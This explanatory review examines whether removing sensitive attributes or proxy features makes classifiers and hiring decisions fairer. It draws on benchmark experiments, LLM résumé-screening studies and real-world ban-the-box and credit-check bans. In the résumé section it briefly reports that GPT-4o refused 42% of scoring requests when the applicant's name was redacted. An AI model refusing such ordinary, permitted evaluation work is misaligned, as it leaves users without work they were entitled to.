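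Developers with real data have to estimate the boundary, and the standard search methods did this badly. GES finished only 9% of the tasks with 80 features within its computing budget, and none of those with 100. HITON-MB found an average of 18% of the boundary with 100 features. Grow-Shrink was the most reliable of the three. At 200 features, the most any of them could handle, the features it selected beat the full set in 99% of tasks for ridge regression but in only 37% for TabPFN.

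For every model, leaving out a boundary feature did more damage than keeping a redundant one. A redundant feature adds an estimation error of roughly σ²/n, which shrinks as records accumulate, but when a boundary feature is missing, more records cannot replace the information that the remaining features lack. With TabPFN, a reduced set was likely to beat the full one only once it included about 80% of the boundary.

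The results come from simulations, and Wan and colleagues note that classification may behave differently from predicting a number. Still, the results suggest that a developer who cares only about accuracy should keep a feature when unsure whether it matters. Removing proxies will often mean removing boundary features. The lender's postcode is a boundary feature because it affects repayment directly.

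### Small and large feature sets on real data

In the best-known evidence that a few features can be enough, Dressel and Farid (2018) found that a classifier using only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions was about as accurate as COMPAS. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, COMPAS takes its input from 137 questions put to defendants after arrest, including whether their parents have ever been to jail and how many of their friends take illegal drugs. Officials can also use COMPAS in rehabilitation and treatment, so the risk score may not depend on every answer.

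For *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Dressel and Farid recruited 400 untrained people online and showed each of them 50 short descriptions of real defendants. The participants predicted who would commit another crime within two years with 62% accuracy, nearly as high as the 65% for COMPAS.

The difficulty of the task probably explains much of this. In the 2016 study of process fairness, the number of prior offences alone gave an accuracy of 63%, and the best of 512 feature subsets reached only 68%. Re-arrest depends partly on chance and on where the police patrol, so a longer questionnaire can't make it much easier to predict. The result therefore doesn't show that two features would be enough for lending or medicine.

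The shorter list is not clearly fairer either. Khodadadian and colleagues gave age and prior offences the two highest discrimination scores of the five COMPAS features they examined, but a developer who selected only the best predictors would keep both.

Zhang and Harman varied the size of the feature set and the amount of training data in *"Ignorance and Prejudice" in Software Fairness* (2021). Extending the feature set improved accuracy, and it improved fairness by an average of 38%. More training data did not improve fairness, and could reduce it when the feature set was insufficient.

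More data could do harm if the lender with two postcodes knows only which group an applicant belongs to. Group B's true repayment rate is 48%, just below the 50% threshold. With records for 100 borrowers from group B, the lender has a nearly four in ten chance of estimating the rate at 50% or more and approving the whole group. With 10,000 records, its estimate is more accurate, so it will almost certainly refuse everyone in group B.

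The effect of adding a feature also depends on which features the lender already uses. The postcode narrows this lender's approval gap, but it would create one for a lender with no other features. An average improvement of 38% doesn't rule out large differences between datasets, so a developer can't assume the next feature will help.

*Less Is More* (Meng, Li and colleagues, 2026) also studies feature engineering for both fairness and performance, but its title suggests the opposite lesson, that fewer features are better. Both lessons could be right, because adding an informative feature reduces prediction error, and so does removing a redundant one when data is scarce.

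### Accuracy after a change of setting

A bank may train a classifier in one region and use it in another. One argument for using fewer features is that the causes of an outcome tend to work the same way everywhere, while other correlations change. A model that used only causes might then lose some accuracy in the region where it was trained but be more accurate elsewhere.

Nastl and Hardt (2024) used real tabular datasets to compare models trained on every feature with models limited to features known to cause the outcome. The models that used every feature were more accurate, even when the setting changed. *Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines* (2023) also cites an earlier finding by Hardt and Kim that using only causal variables reduced accuracy.

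*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust et al., 2026) gives two reasons why ordinary training often predicts better than training only on features that are stable across populations. Developers usually can't identify the stable features from the data they have, and those features may predict poorly. In the paper's skin cancer example, some symptoms may look different in a population with different skin tones, but a model that ignores every symptom loses a lot of information, including any from symptoms that look the same in both populations.

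A few labelled cases from the new setting can help a developer choose between feature sets. For linear regression, Kostin and colleagues proved that if two feature sets differ in error by Δ there, telling them apart takes a number of cases roughly proportional to 1/Δ. No method can reliably do this with fewer. Causal knowledge therefore helps most after a large change, when the wrong features clearly increase error.

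These studies are about the causes of the label, whereas causal approaches to fairness select features by their relation to S. The studies still make it harder to promise that a causally selected model will make up for lost accuracy by performing better in other settings, though they don't refute those approaches.

### Total unfairness as features are added

In the accounting identity that Elzayn and Goldin proved for calibrated scores, total unfairness is error imbalance plus miscalibration. In terms of the score R, this is

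total unfairness = average of Cov(R, S | Y) + average of Cov(Y, S | R)

Total unfairness is the sum of error imbalance among people with the same label and miscalibration among people with the same score. For a yes-or-no label, this sum is proportional to the mean squared error, so any feature that reduces that error also reduces total unfairness.

Elzayn and Goldin trained four kinds of classifier on COMPAS, Adult, German Credit and a bank marketing dataset, leaving out the sensitive attribute. They started with one feature and added the others in the order each dataset lists them, recalibrating each model. Total unfairness fell roughly steadily as they added features, while the balance between error imbalance and miscalibration shifted, and the components sometimes changed sign.

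The identity guarantees that total unfairness falls when accuracy improves, so the observed fall is weaker evidence than it looks. The experiment also shows that the identity holds closely in samples of ordinary size, and that the two kinds of unfairness don't fall together. In a separate test, Elzayn and Goldin applied standard fairness methods to the same datasets. Methods that reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase the other, and often increased the total by making the model less accurate.

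The measure also has properties a regulator might dislike. Unfairness in one direction can cancel unfairness in the other. Scores at which nearly everyone belongs to one group carry little weight, even if the few people outside that group do badly there. Like equalized odds, the measure also takes the label as given.

#### Why the demographic parity gap can grow

A step in the proof of the identity shows how the total can fall while the groups' average scores move apart:

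difference in average scores = difference in base rates − miscalibration / Var(S)

A model with no features gives everyone the same score, so the difference is zero and miscalibration is at its highest. As features make the score more informative about each group, miscalibration tends to fall and the averages move towards the base rates. These are the figures for the lender with two postcodes:

| Features | Total unfairness | Miscalibration | Difference in average scores |
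|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 points |
| Postcode | 0.05 | 0 | 24 points |
| Enough for perfect prediction | 0 | 0 | 24 points |

Adding the postcode makes the lender fairer by Elzayn and Goldin's measure and less fair by demographic parity. The approval gap is 60 points, larger than the difference in average scores, because the threshold completely separates the two postcodes.

The difference in average scores can also exceed the difference in base rates. This happens when a blind model underestimates the disadvantaged group, as with the negative γ in the linear model. Adding a feature that corrects the underestimate then narrows the difference in scores.

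### How much signal fair features can keep

Removing all information about S imposes demographic parity and reduces accuracy by an amount that grows with the difference in base rates. In *The Pokémon Theorem*, Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) consider a developer who also wants equal error rates. They prove that when the groups' data differ, a model can pass any finite checklist of fairness criteria and still fail another.

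Their result about features is easiest to see for yes-or-no decisions. The predictive signal in a group is its true positive rate minus its false positive rate, which is 1 for perfect decisions and 0 for decisions unrelated to the label. Write π for a group's base rate. Splitting each group's approval rate into its true and false positives gives

approval gap = π(a) × gap in true positive rates + (1 − π(a)) × gap in false positive rates + [π(a) − π(b)] × signal in b

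All the gaps here are a's rate minus b's. Let ε be the size of the approval gap and ρ the larger of the two gaps in error rates. Rearranging, and doing the same for group a, gives

signal in either group ≤ (ε + ρ) / |π(a) − π(b)|

If ε and ρ are both zero and the base rates differ, the signal must be zero. Matsui Smola and Smola prove the general version for any features computed from the data, which includes any subset of the original columns. So when base rates differ, no selection of features can make both the overall distributions and the distributions within each label class match across groups and still predict the label.

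Approximate fairness is much less restrictive, especially when base rates are close. For a signal of 0.5, ε + ρ must be at least 0.10 on Adult, where base rates differ by 20 points, but only 0.035 on the Folktables employment task, where they differ by 7.

The bound also explains little of the lender's disparity. Approving only northerners gives a signal of 0.32 in group A and 0.26 in group B. With base rates 24 points apart, a signal of 0.32 requires ε + ρ of about 0.08, but the lender's total is 1.16. A lender that used group membership could approve about 47 northerners in A and, in B, all 20 northerners and about 22 southerners. The groups' error rates would then match, and the approval gap would be 4 points. But the signal would fall to 0.19 in both groups, and accuracy would fall from 70% to 58%, which is less accurate than approving everyone.

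Matsui Smola and Smola tested the bound on Adult, COMPAS and Californian census data. Most of the three kinds of model they trained to learn fair features fell well below the bound, so they lost more signal than the theorem requires. Randomised thresholds for each group reached the bound as long as the error rates were exactly equal. Exceeding it required unequal error rates, and all of the extra signal came from the group whose outcomes were easier to predict.

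On all 30 combinations of dataset and random split, making error rates exactly equal removed no signal from the harder-to-predict group. This isn't a general rule, since both of the lender's groups lose signal. But the result does show why a rise in average accuracy may not help the group that the model already predicts badly.

### Accuracy within the smaller group

Average accuracy counts each group in proportion to its size:

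overall accuracy = share of a × accuracy in a + share of b × accuracy in b

Suppose 90% of a lender's applicants belong to group A and 10% to group B, and the classifier is correct for 80% of the applicants in each group. The data includes rent payments, which help predict repayment only in group B, because its members rarely have mortgages or credit cards. Dropping the rent data reduces accuracy in group B to 70% and leaves accuracy in group A unchanged, so overall accuracy falls only to 79%. In a test sample of 1,000 people, chance alone typically moves measured accuracy by about 1.3 points, so a developer who looked only at the average could easily dismiss the change as noise.

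Feature selection that maximizes overall accuracy can leave out features that mainly help a smaller group. If group A makes up 90% of the data and group B 10%, a program with room for one more feature will choose one that adds 2 points of accuracy in group A over rent records that add 10 points in group B, because the overall gains are 1.8 points and 1 point. To be chosen, a feature that helps only group B has to improve accuracy there by more than nine times as much as the competing feature does in group A. Many-objective selection can avoid this if the developer makes accuracy in each group a separate objective.

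If few members of a group have a positive label, even the group's own accuracy can stay high when the model fails to identify them. On Adult, a standard model is right about women 93% of the time. A model that predicted a low income for every woman would still be right 89% of the time, although its true positive rate for women would be zero. Women make up about a third of the dataset, so overall accuracy would fall by little more than one percentage point. Reporting true and false positive rates for each group would reveal the problem.

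Small groups also give a developer less evidence for choosing between feature sets. With 100 people from group B, chance typically moves the measured accuracy in that group by about 4 points, so the developer would probably notice the 10-point loss from dropping the rent records but not a 3-point loss. If the smaller group is treated as the new setting in Kostin and colleagues' result, the number of its members with known outcomes limits how small a difference between two feature sets anyone could detect, however many records the lender has for group A.

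## Does dropping features narrow group gaps in experiments?

The most direct way to test feature removal is to train a classifier with and without the suspect features and compare the gaps between groups. Researchers have done this with tabular data and run similar tests on biographies and résumés. Dropping the sensitive attribute has usually narrowed the gap a little, but the size of the change, and sometimes its direction, depends on the data, the classifier and the measure.

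### Dropping columns from slightly different datasets

Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*, asked whether a remedy that works on one dataset still works on a slightly different one. They generated the different ones themselves:

1. A causal discovery program examines a real dataset and infers which variables affect which. It usually leaves some arrows undecided. On Adult, one program couldn't tell whether sex affects occupation or occupation affects sex.
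2. The researchers fill in the undecided arrows in every permitted way. Two undecided arrows on Adult gave up to four complete graphs.
3. For each graph they estimate the strength of every arrow, make 1,000 versions with slightly different strengths, and generate artificial people from them. They discard anyone who looks too unlike the people in the real data.
4. A search program looks for two of these datasets on which the same remedy has the most different effects on the equal opportunity gap.

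Four of the eight practices tested drop or select features. The first drops the sensitive attribute S. The other three are standard selection tools that rank features by their link to the label, without regard to S. SelectKBest keeps the k highest-ranked features, here at least half of them. SelectFpr keeps every feature whose link to the label is statistically significant at the 5% level. SelectPercentile keeps the top tenth, which is one feature in a dataset of ten.

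This table shows how dropping S changed the equal opportunity gap. A minus sign means the gap narrowed. The figures for generated data are for logistic regression.

| Dataset and attribute | Original data | Two generated datasets | Two generated datasets, shifted base rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | −0.09 | −0.01 and −0.47 | +0.24 and −0.26 |
| COMPAS, race | −0.05 | −0.02 and −0.12 | +0.09 and −0.02 |
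| Bank marketing, age | −0.03 | 0.00 and −0.36 | +0.12 and −0.06 |
| Law School, sex | −0.03 | −0.04 and −0.10 | +0.03 and +0.01 |
| Student results, sex | −0.02 | −0.02 and −0.05 | +0.01 and −0.01 |
| Heart disease, sex | +0.05 | −0.18 and −0.55 | +0.16 and −0.02 |

The clearest evidence here comes from the original data, which Monjezi and colleagues treat as a side test. Dropping S narrowed the gap on five of the six datasets, by 0.02 to 0.09. The exception, the heart disease dataset, has only 297 people, so chance could explain its result.

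The largest reductions in the gap on the generated data came with large drops in F1. The gap fell by 0.36 on the bank data and 0.55 on the heart data, but F1 fell by 0.84 and 0.78 respectively. Since F1 cannot exceed 1, these classifiers had become nearly useless at identifying positive cases. Their smaller gaps are therefore unimpressive, because a classifier that approves nobody also has no gap. The COMPAS result is more convincing because the gap narrowed by 0.12 while F1 rose slightly. The direction of the effect could change with other classifiers. On Adult, dropping sex from a decision tree widened the gap by 0.06 on one generated dataset and narrowed it by 0.06 on the other.

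The selection tools gave less consistent results. These are the changes in the gap on the generated data, again for logistic regression.

| Dataset | SelectKBest | SelectFpr | SelectPercentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | +0.23 and −0.08 | +0.10 and −0.01 | +0.29 and −0.44 |
| COMPAS | +0.06 and −0.04 | +0.05 and −0.03 | +0.08 and −0.07 |
| Bank marketing | +0.29 and −0.01 | +0.06 and −0.01 | +0.96 and −0.06 |
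| Law School | +0.05 and −0.03 | 0.00 and 0.00 | +0.06 and −0.02 |
| Student results | +0.01 and −0.02 | +0.03 and −0.02 | +0.02 and −0.03 |
| Heart disease | +0.10 and −0.14 | +0.10 and −0.14 | +0.06 and −0.33 |

SelectPercentile had the most extreme effects, probably because it leaves so few features. A classifier with only one or two features can behave like the lender who saw only group membership. SelectFpr had the steadiest effects. On the original data, none of the three tools changed the gap by more than 0.05. Across the 18 combinations of tool and dataset, the tools widened the gap ten times and narrowed it twice.

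The search favors extreme cases, so the generated data show how much results can differ, not how much they usually do. It also provides little evidence about causal direction. Graphs that imply the same independences can produce exactly the same data if their formulas are flexible enough, and a classifier would then behave identically whichever graph was true. The differences must therefore come from the simple formulas that Monjezi and colleagues used and from random variation. For SelectFpr, both datasets in every pair came from the same graph with different arrow strengths.

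In the published figures, dropping S changed accuracy and the gap by the same amount, to two decimal places, on the first generated dataset of each pair, for all six datasets. This looks like a copying error. The text also describes a pair of Adult datasets, with changes of −0.13 and +0.09, that does not appear in the table.

#### Shifted base rates

Monjezi and colleagues then raised everyone's chance of a positive label by a random amount to imitate real changes, such as a rise in the share of high earners in American census data from 30% in 2015 to 39% in 2016. Dropping S could now widen the gap on all six datasets. SelectPercentile widened it by 0.40 on one version of Adult and narrowed it by 0.33 on another. SelectFpr changed it by no more than 0.02 on Adult, but widened it by 0.12 on one version of the heart data.

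They leave the reasons to future work, but one plausible reason is the decision threshold. In the linear model used earlier for unawareness, the same removal narrowed the approval gap at one threshold and widened it at another. If everyone's chances rise while the threshold stays at 50%, different people are close to it, and removal affects them differently. So a bank that tested a remedy on last year's applicants has some reason to test it again this year.

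### Removing proxies from Adult

An earlier experiment, in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection* (Cornacchia, Anelli and colleagues, 2023), removed much more than S. It compared two versions of Adult. The first left out gender and marital status. The second also left out age, race and every feature whose correlation with any of these four attributes was above 0.35. Only six features remained: education, occupation, type of employer, weekly hours, capital gains and capital losses. Neither version includes gender, so the comparison tests the removal of proxies.

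The best AUC for predicting gender fell from 0.94 to 0.80, so the six remaining features were still a fairly strong proxy.

Cornacchia and colleagues also tested what each classifier had learned. For each person a classifier refused, a program made 100 altered versions of that person's record that the classifier would accept. A second classifier predicted gender from each altered record. If it often labels women's altered records as male but rarely labels men's as female, the first classifier may favor male characteristics. The last column below gives the difference between these two rates.

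| Classifier | Accuracy | Equal opportunity gap | Difference in gender flips, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 81.0% → 73.7% | 0.055 → 0.070 | 67 → 40 |
| Decision tree | 81.6% → 80.2% | 0.076 → 0.049 | 70 → 40 |
| Support vector machine | 85.4% → 80.6% | 0.064 → 0.035 | 74 → 18 |
| LightGBM | 86.6% → 83.7% | 0.038 → 0.047 | 71 → 56 |
| XGBoost | 87.0% → 83.8% | 0.064 → 0.040 | 70 → 69 |
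| Random forest | 85.3% → 82.7% | 0.022 → 0.070 | 73 → 71 |
| Neural network | 84.9% → 81.6% | 0.053 → 0.017 | 71 → 92 |

Accuracy fell for every classifier, and for logistic regression it fell below 75%, the accuracy of predicting a low income for everyone. The gap narrowed for four classifiers and widened for three. Cornacchia and colleagues conclude that removing sensitive information did not improve equity, though they also describe the gaps after removal as generally better.

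The data can't really support either statement. The test set contains only about 165 women with high incomes, so chance alone would typically move a measured gap by about 0.04, more than all but one of the changes in the table. The gaps were also small to begin with, so removing features could narrow them only a little. Ceccon and colleagues started with a much larger gap on Adult, between married and unmarried people, and dropping the single strongest proxy narrowed it sharply. The causal method SFCF also narrowed the average equalized odds gap more than dropping S alone did, though it lost some accuracy.

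The pattern is clearer in the flip test, where removing correlated features greatly reduced the difference for logistic regression and the support vector machine but hardly changed it for XGBoost or the random forest. This fits the explanation that non-linear proxies remained and that more flexible classifiers could use them. But the test cannot show whether using these proxies is unfair. If longer working hours raise a person's predicted income, and men work longer hours on average, then the version of a woman's record that the classifier accepts will tend to resemble a man's.

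### Deleting words from biographies

Text has no column for the sensitive attribute, so a developer has to delete words to remove it. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 online biographies of people in 28 occupations for *Bias in Bios*. They trained classifiers to predict each person's occupation from the biography without its first sentence, which named the occupation. Then they repeated the test after deleting first names, pronouns such as "she" and "his", and titles such as "Mrs".

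For each occupation they measured the true positive rate for women minus the rate for men. Deleting the words reduced these gaps and left overall accuracy about the same. Significant gaps remained, and they still followed the make-up of each occupation, with classifiers better at recognising women in occupations where women were common. The correlation between the gap and the share of women fell only modestly for all three ways of representing the text:

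- from 0.85 to 0.74 when the classifier saw only which words appeared
- from 0.86 to 0.71 when it saw an average of numerical word meanings
- from 0.82 to 0.74 when a neural network read the words in order

These correlations measure how closely the gaps follow the make-up of occupations, not how large the gaps are, so they may understate the benefit of deletion.

The remaining pattern can make an existing imbalance worse. Suppose 20 of 100 surgeons are women, and a recruiter's classifier recognises 50% of the women and 70% of the men. It finds 10 women and 56 men, so women make up 15% of the surgeons the recruiter sees instead of 20%. De-Arteaga and colleagues compare deleting gendered words to putting a curtain in front of a musician at an audition, where the judges may still guess the candidate's gender from the sound of their shoes.

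### Résumés without names

Employers increasingly use language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, to screen résumés. An obvious precaution is to remove the applicant's name. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 60 résumés in a standard Japanese format. Five models scored each résumé from 1 to 10 under 12 male and 12 female first names.

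Résumés with women's names scored 0.16 points higher on average. An instruction to disregard name and gender made no significant difference. In the comparison of named and redacted résumés, women's advantage was 0.139 points, and removing the name eliminated 0.135 points of it. This result excludes OpenAI's GPT-4o, which refused 42% of the requests when a placeholder replaced the name.

The male and female versions of the résumés in this experiment differed only in the name, so removing it made them identical and could hardly have failed to close the gap. The experiment does show that the models were responding to the name, and that deleting it worked where telling them to ignore it did not. Real résumés by men and women differ in other ways too, so removing the name would not make them identical.

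In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 résumés without names for jobs in Singapore. They then made 40 versions of each, keeping the qualifications the same but adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of men or women from four ethnic groups. The language models they tested identified ethnicity with F1 scores of 0.93 to 1.00 and gender with scores of 0.91 to 0.98.

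Different parts of the résumé revealed ethnicity and gender. Google's Gemini 3 Flash identified ethnicity almost perfectly from the language line alone. That line didn't improve the model's gender score, which was 0.47, close to guessing. Adding activities raised the gender score to 0.77, volunteering to 0.86 and hobbies to 0.98. Hiding gender would therefore mean deleting nearly everything personal. Deleting only the language line might not hide ethnicity either. Tan and colleagues always removed that line last, so their test doesn't show whether the other additions also reveal ethnicity.

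The additions also affected hiring decisions. When 18 models compared each version with the same résumé without the additions, the win rates of the most and least favoured groups differed by 6.5 percentage points on average. Chinese men usually came first, and Indian candidates did worst. The rankings were similar across models. Asking the models to explain their decisions didn't reliably reduce the disparity, which grew slightly on average. No version included names, so the experiment measures the disparity that remains after anonymisation, not how much anonymisation changed it.

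Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, found that models can identify an applicant's background without it affecting the score. They made 620 versions of 20 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney, varying the descriptions of community work and interests but always listing English as the only language. Nine smaller, downloadable models identified the intended background 76% of the time. They were always right when the cues were explicit, but their success ranged from 9% to 69% when the cues were faintest. When the models scored the applicants, any common difference between minority and Anglo candidates was below 0.13 points out of 100.

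The two studies used different models, countries and cues, so their results don't necessarily conflict. Tan and colleagues chose stereotypical markers, such as volunteering at a mosque, which ordinary résumés may lack. Chen and Xiao's scoring test was also not very sensitive, since scores clustered and most models shortlisted everyone.

Other work suggests that names are only part of the problem. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) examined German résumés written by language models and found that gender remained recoverable after both anonymisation and gender-neutral rewording. It did not test whether this changed hiring decisions. *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (2025) found that recent models had reduced explicit gender and race bias, but that bias related to educational background persisted. Removing names cannot correct this educational bias, and removing the education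 section would be impractical for an employer.

### Conditions that affect the result

Dropping S matters most when S adds information about the label that the other features lack. In *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness*, Rudoler, Asemota and Hooker (2026) used conditional mutual information to estimate how much S adds on two common benchmarks. The estimate was 0.0008 for sex on Adult and 0.0001 for race on Law School, where the margin of error included zero. Yet the groups' average predicted chances of a positive label differed by 18 percentage points on Adult and 19 on Law School. Dropping S should leave nearly all of the demographic parity gap in place on these datasets, because the other features account for it.

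This doesn't rule out the improvement of 0.09 that Monjezi and colleagues found on Adult. Logistic regression may rely on sex for information that a more flexible model would get from other columns, and a small change in scores can reverse decisions near the threshold. In the Japanese résumés, by contrast, the models' scores depended directly on the name and nothing else revealed gender. Removing the name therefore eliminated almost the whole effect, as the linear formula predicts when there are no proxies.

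Rudoler and colleagues also used simulated data to show why choosing the best predictors is not enough. Some features affected both group membership and the label, while others affected only the label. Group membership stopped adding information about the label only when the analysis included all the features that affected both. A tool such as SelectKBest may drop one of these features because it predicts the label weakly, and the classifier can then improve its predictions by using S or its proxies.

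Where proxies exist, the effect of dropping features depends on how concentrated the proxies are. The strongest proxy on Adult accounted for much of the marital status gap, so dropping one column helped. Information about ethnicity in résumés seems to be more spread out. In Singapore, the language line was enough to reveal it, but the models that Chen and Xiao tested could usually still identify an applicant's background when every résumé listed the same language. Cornacchia and colleagues could still predict gender after deleting more than half the columns in Adult. De-Arteaga and colleagues faced a similar problem with hundreds of thousands of biographies. Chen and Xiao's scores show that a strong proxy may have no effect on decisions.

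None of these experiments isolates the case where a feature means different things in different groups. The closest evidence is a simulation of college admissions by Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, in which a model that ignored race admitted far fewer Black students than one that used it. The wider gap on the original heart data would fit the same explanation if symptoms differ between men and women, but the dataset is too small to show it.

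### When the fairness measure reverses the verdict

The choice of measure is especially important when groups have different base rates. On most of their tabular datasets, Parikh and colleagues nearly closed the demographic parity gap but widened the equalized odds gap. Monjezi and colleagues measured only the equal opportunity gap, so their results don't show whether the same removals would have narrowed or widened the gap on another measure.

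A single classifier can also do well on one fairness measure and badly on another. After Cornacchia and colleagues removed the proxies from the Adult dataset, the neural network had the smallest equal opportunity gap of the seven classifiers but the worst result on the flip test.

For language models, the form of the question can affect the measured disparity as much as the formula does. Chen and Xiao also asked models to choose between pairs of résumés. When the models had to pick a winner, they mostly picked whichever résumé came first, and the selection rate for minority candidates was 39% of the rate for Anglo candidates, far below the 80% threshold for disparate impact. When the models could declare a tie, seven of the nine did so at least 94% of the time, and the disparity disappeared.

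Chen and Xiao regard the figure of 0.39 as an artefact of the test. That is reasonable if the aim is to find out whether a model rates one applicant above the other. But an employer with one vacancy can't hire both, and if it makes the model choose, the artefact affects who is hired. The ban on ties also can't explain the disparities in Singapore, because Tan and colleagues allowed ties and showed each pair in both orders.

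## What happened when information was removed from real decisions

When a developer changes a classifier's inputs in a benchmark experiment, nothing else changes in response. When a law or a hospital removes information from real decisions, the people making them may guess at what is missing or start asking for something else. The effect of removing information therefore depends heavily on whether a person or an algorithm decides.

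### Criminal records on job applications

Many American job application forms have a box for applicants to tick if they have a criminal conviction. "Ban-the-box" rules, which 37 states and 150 cities and counties had adopted in some form by 2021, make employers wait until later in the hiring process to ask. Supporters hoped that this would help people with records and, because Black men are more likely to have one, narrow the racial gap in employment. But the theorem about dropped features suggests that an employer who can't see the record has more reason to look at race.

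Agan and Starr (2018), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, tested the effect of removing information on human decision-makers. They sent about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after bans on asking about criminal records on job applications took effect there in 2015. The jobs were mostly entry-level work in shops and restaurants, where local managers decide whom to call. They sent the applications in pairs, one with a distinctively Black name and one with a distinctively white name, and assigned felony convictions at random.

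Employers that asked about criminal records on job applications were 63% more likely to call applicants without a record than those with one. Before the ban on this question, white applicants to these employers received 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants, and after the ban they received 43% more.

An earlier draft, *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination* (2016), puts the second figure at 45% and gives the callback rates at employers that removed the box.

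| Applicant's name | Before, with a record | Before, no record | After, record hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 8.4% | 12.7% | 11.0% |
| White | 8.8% | 13.8% | 15.0% |

After adjusting for a rise in callbacks at other employers, callback rates rose by 4.9 percentage points for white men with criminal records and 1.3 points for Black men with records. Rates barely fell for white men without records, but fell by 3.0 points for Black men without records. The ban therefore helped men with records, but most of the benefit went to white men, and it hurt Black men without records.

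The gap was wider than accurate guesses about convictions would have produced. According to the draft, 29.4% of Black men and 24.7% of white men aged 25 without college degrees have a conviction. If managers had weighted their old callback rates by those shares, they would have called about 11.4% of Black applicants and 12.6% of white ones, a gap of just over 1 point. The actual gap was 4 points. Agan and Starr think employers overestimate the racial difference in conviction rates. The numbers are also consistent with managers already preferring white applicants and relying on that preference more once they had less information.

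#### How firm is the estimate?

Agan and Starr could not randomly assign the ban, so they used employers that had never asked about records as a comparison. Their estimate is

(change in the white–Black gap where the box went) − (change in the gap elsewhere)

At employers that removed the box, the gap grew from 0.8 to 4.0 points. At the other employers, it shrank from 2.7 to 2.2 points. The estimated effect of removing the box is the difference between these two changes, 3.2 + 0.5 = 3.7 points.

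This assumes that the gap would have changed equally at both kinds of employer without the ban. Agan and Starr acknowledge that their data don't go back far enough to check earlier trends. They find the assumption plausible because national chains usually decide whether to include the box, while local managers decide whom to call. The estimates are only just statistically significant, with p-values of around 0.04.

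Callbacks also don't always lead to jobs, and only about half of real applicants have a name that signals their race. But real applications contain other clues to race, such as a school or neighbourhood, which the fictitious ones kept fairly neutral.

#### Employment after the bans

If the bans had the same effect across the labour market, fewer young Black men should have found work. Doleac and Hansen (2020) used national survey data to compare places that adopted bans at different times, and estimated that a ban reduced employment among young, low-skilled Black men by 3.4 percentage points.

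Later work has cast doubt on that figure. *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box*, a working paper from the US Census Bureau, corrected errors in how the earlier study coded the laws. The corrections hardly changed the estimate from the Current Population Survey. In the much larger American Community Survey, the corrected data showed no significant effect, and the difference between the two surveys was too large to attribute to chance.

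Kaestner and Wang (2024), in *Ban-the-Box Laws*, extended the analysis of the Current Population Survey to 2019, when many more bans covered private employers. From 2004 to 2014, they found that bans were associated with a fall of 3 to 4 percentage points in employment among young Black men without college degrees, similar to Doleac and Hansen's result. They found a rise of 2 points from 2014 to 2019, and no significant effect over the whole period. The early fall came mainly from bans that applied only to state government jobs, and Kaestner and Wang consider an effect of that size implausible. They suggest that it may be spurious, though a tighter labour market after 2014 could also explain the difference between the two periods.

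These findings don't refute the field experiment, which followed identical applicants at employers known to have removed the box. A survey covers everyone in a place with a ban, including people who never apply to an employer that obeys it. Kaestner and Wang cite a study of Minneapolis–St Paul in which 21% of businesses still illegally had the question on their forms in 2016. A real effect on callbacks could easily be too diluted to show up in employment figures. The experiment is good evidence of how managers react to missing information but weak evidence that the bans have reduced Black employment overall.

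The benefit to people with criminal records is also uncertain. *Do ban-the-box policies increase the hiring of applicants with criminal records?* (Weiss, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) summarises studies with conflicting results. One found no effect on employment in Seattle, and another found that people with records earned slightly less after a ban in Massachusetts. A third found that their public-sector employment rose by 4% to 18%.

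Weiss and colleagues studied a public medical centre in Texas that voluntarily stopped asking applicants about criminal records in 2014. Using data on 22,946 applications that had reached a conditional offer, they found little or no change in the rate at which people with records got that far. Offers to people convicted of drunk driving fell slightly. The applicants who lost most were not always those whose offences the employer had disliked most when it could see them, so the researchers doubt that managers were secretly asking about records. They think managers more likely gave more weight to traits that go with certain offences. The data don't record race, and every department changed its policy at once, so there was no comparison group.

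### Credit reports

Several American states bar employers from using applicants' credit reports. Black Americans have lower credit scores on average, so a ban seems like a sensible way to remove a proxy for race. People, rather than a classifier, then interpret the remaining information.

Bartik and Nelson's *Deleting a Signal* (2025) found that these bans reduced the job-finding rate of Black job-seekers by 3 percentage points. The working-paper version also found that Black new hires became 4 percentage points more likely to lose their jobs involuntarily, which suggests that employers were choosing less suitable people.

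Their explanation doesn't require employers to hold any belief about Black applicants' average credit. The harm from removing a signal depends on how precise it is compared with the other signals available for the same group, and they argue that interviews are a noisier signal for Black applicants. A standard formula shows how this works. An employer who combines several signals of an applicant's ability will estimate it as

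(w₀ × group average + w₁ × interview + w₂ × credit report) / (w₀ + w₁ + w₂)

where a more precise signal gets a larger weight. Take two applicants who both score 70 in the interview and 70 on the credit report, from groups that both average 50. Let the group average and the credit report each have a weight of 1. The interview has a weight of 4 for one applicant and 0.5 for the other. (All these numbers are invented.)

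| Applicant | Estimate with credit report | Estimate without it |
|---|---|---|
| Precise interview | 66.7 | 66.0 |
| Noisy interview | 62.0 | 56.7 |

If the employer hires people with an estimate above 60, the ban prevents only the second applicant from being hired, although the groups are equally able and have equally good credit. The employer no longer has enough information to distinguish a strong member of the second group from an average one.

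The effect can reverse when employers are less selective. An applicant from the second group who scores 30 on both signals gets an estimate of 38 with the credit report and 43 without it. An employer with a cut-off of 40 would reject this applicant before the ban and hire them after it.

Another explanation doesn't rely on interviews. *No More Credit Score*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, found that employers responded to the bans on credit checks by asking for more education and experience. Employment rose in the areas with the lowest credit scores, but the paper concludes that people with mid-to-low scores, people under 22 and Black workers did relatively worse. An employer who replaces a credit check with a degree requirement is still using a proxy, and the new one may exclude more Black applicants. Both mechanisms could easily operate together.

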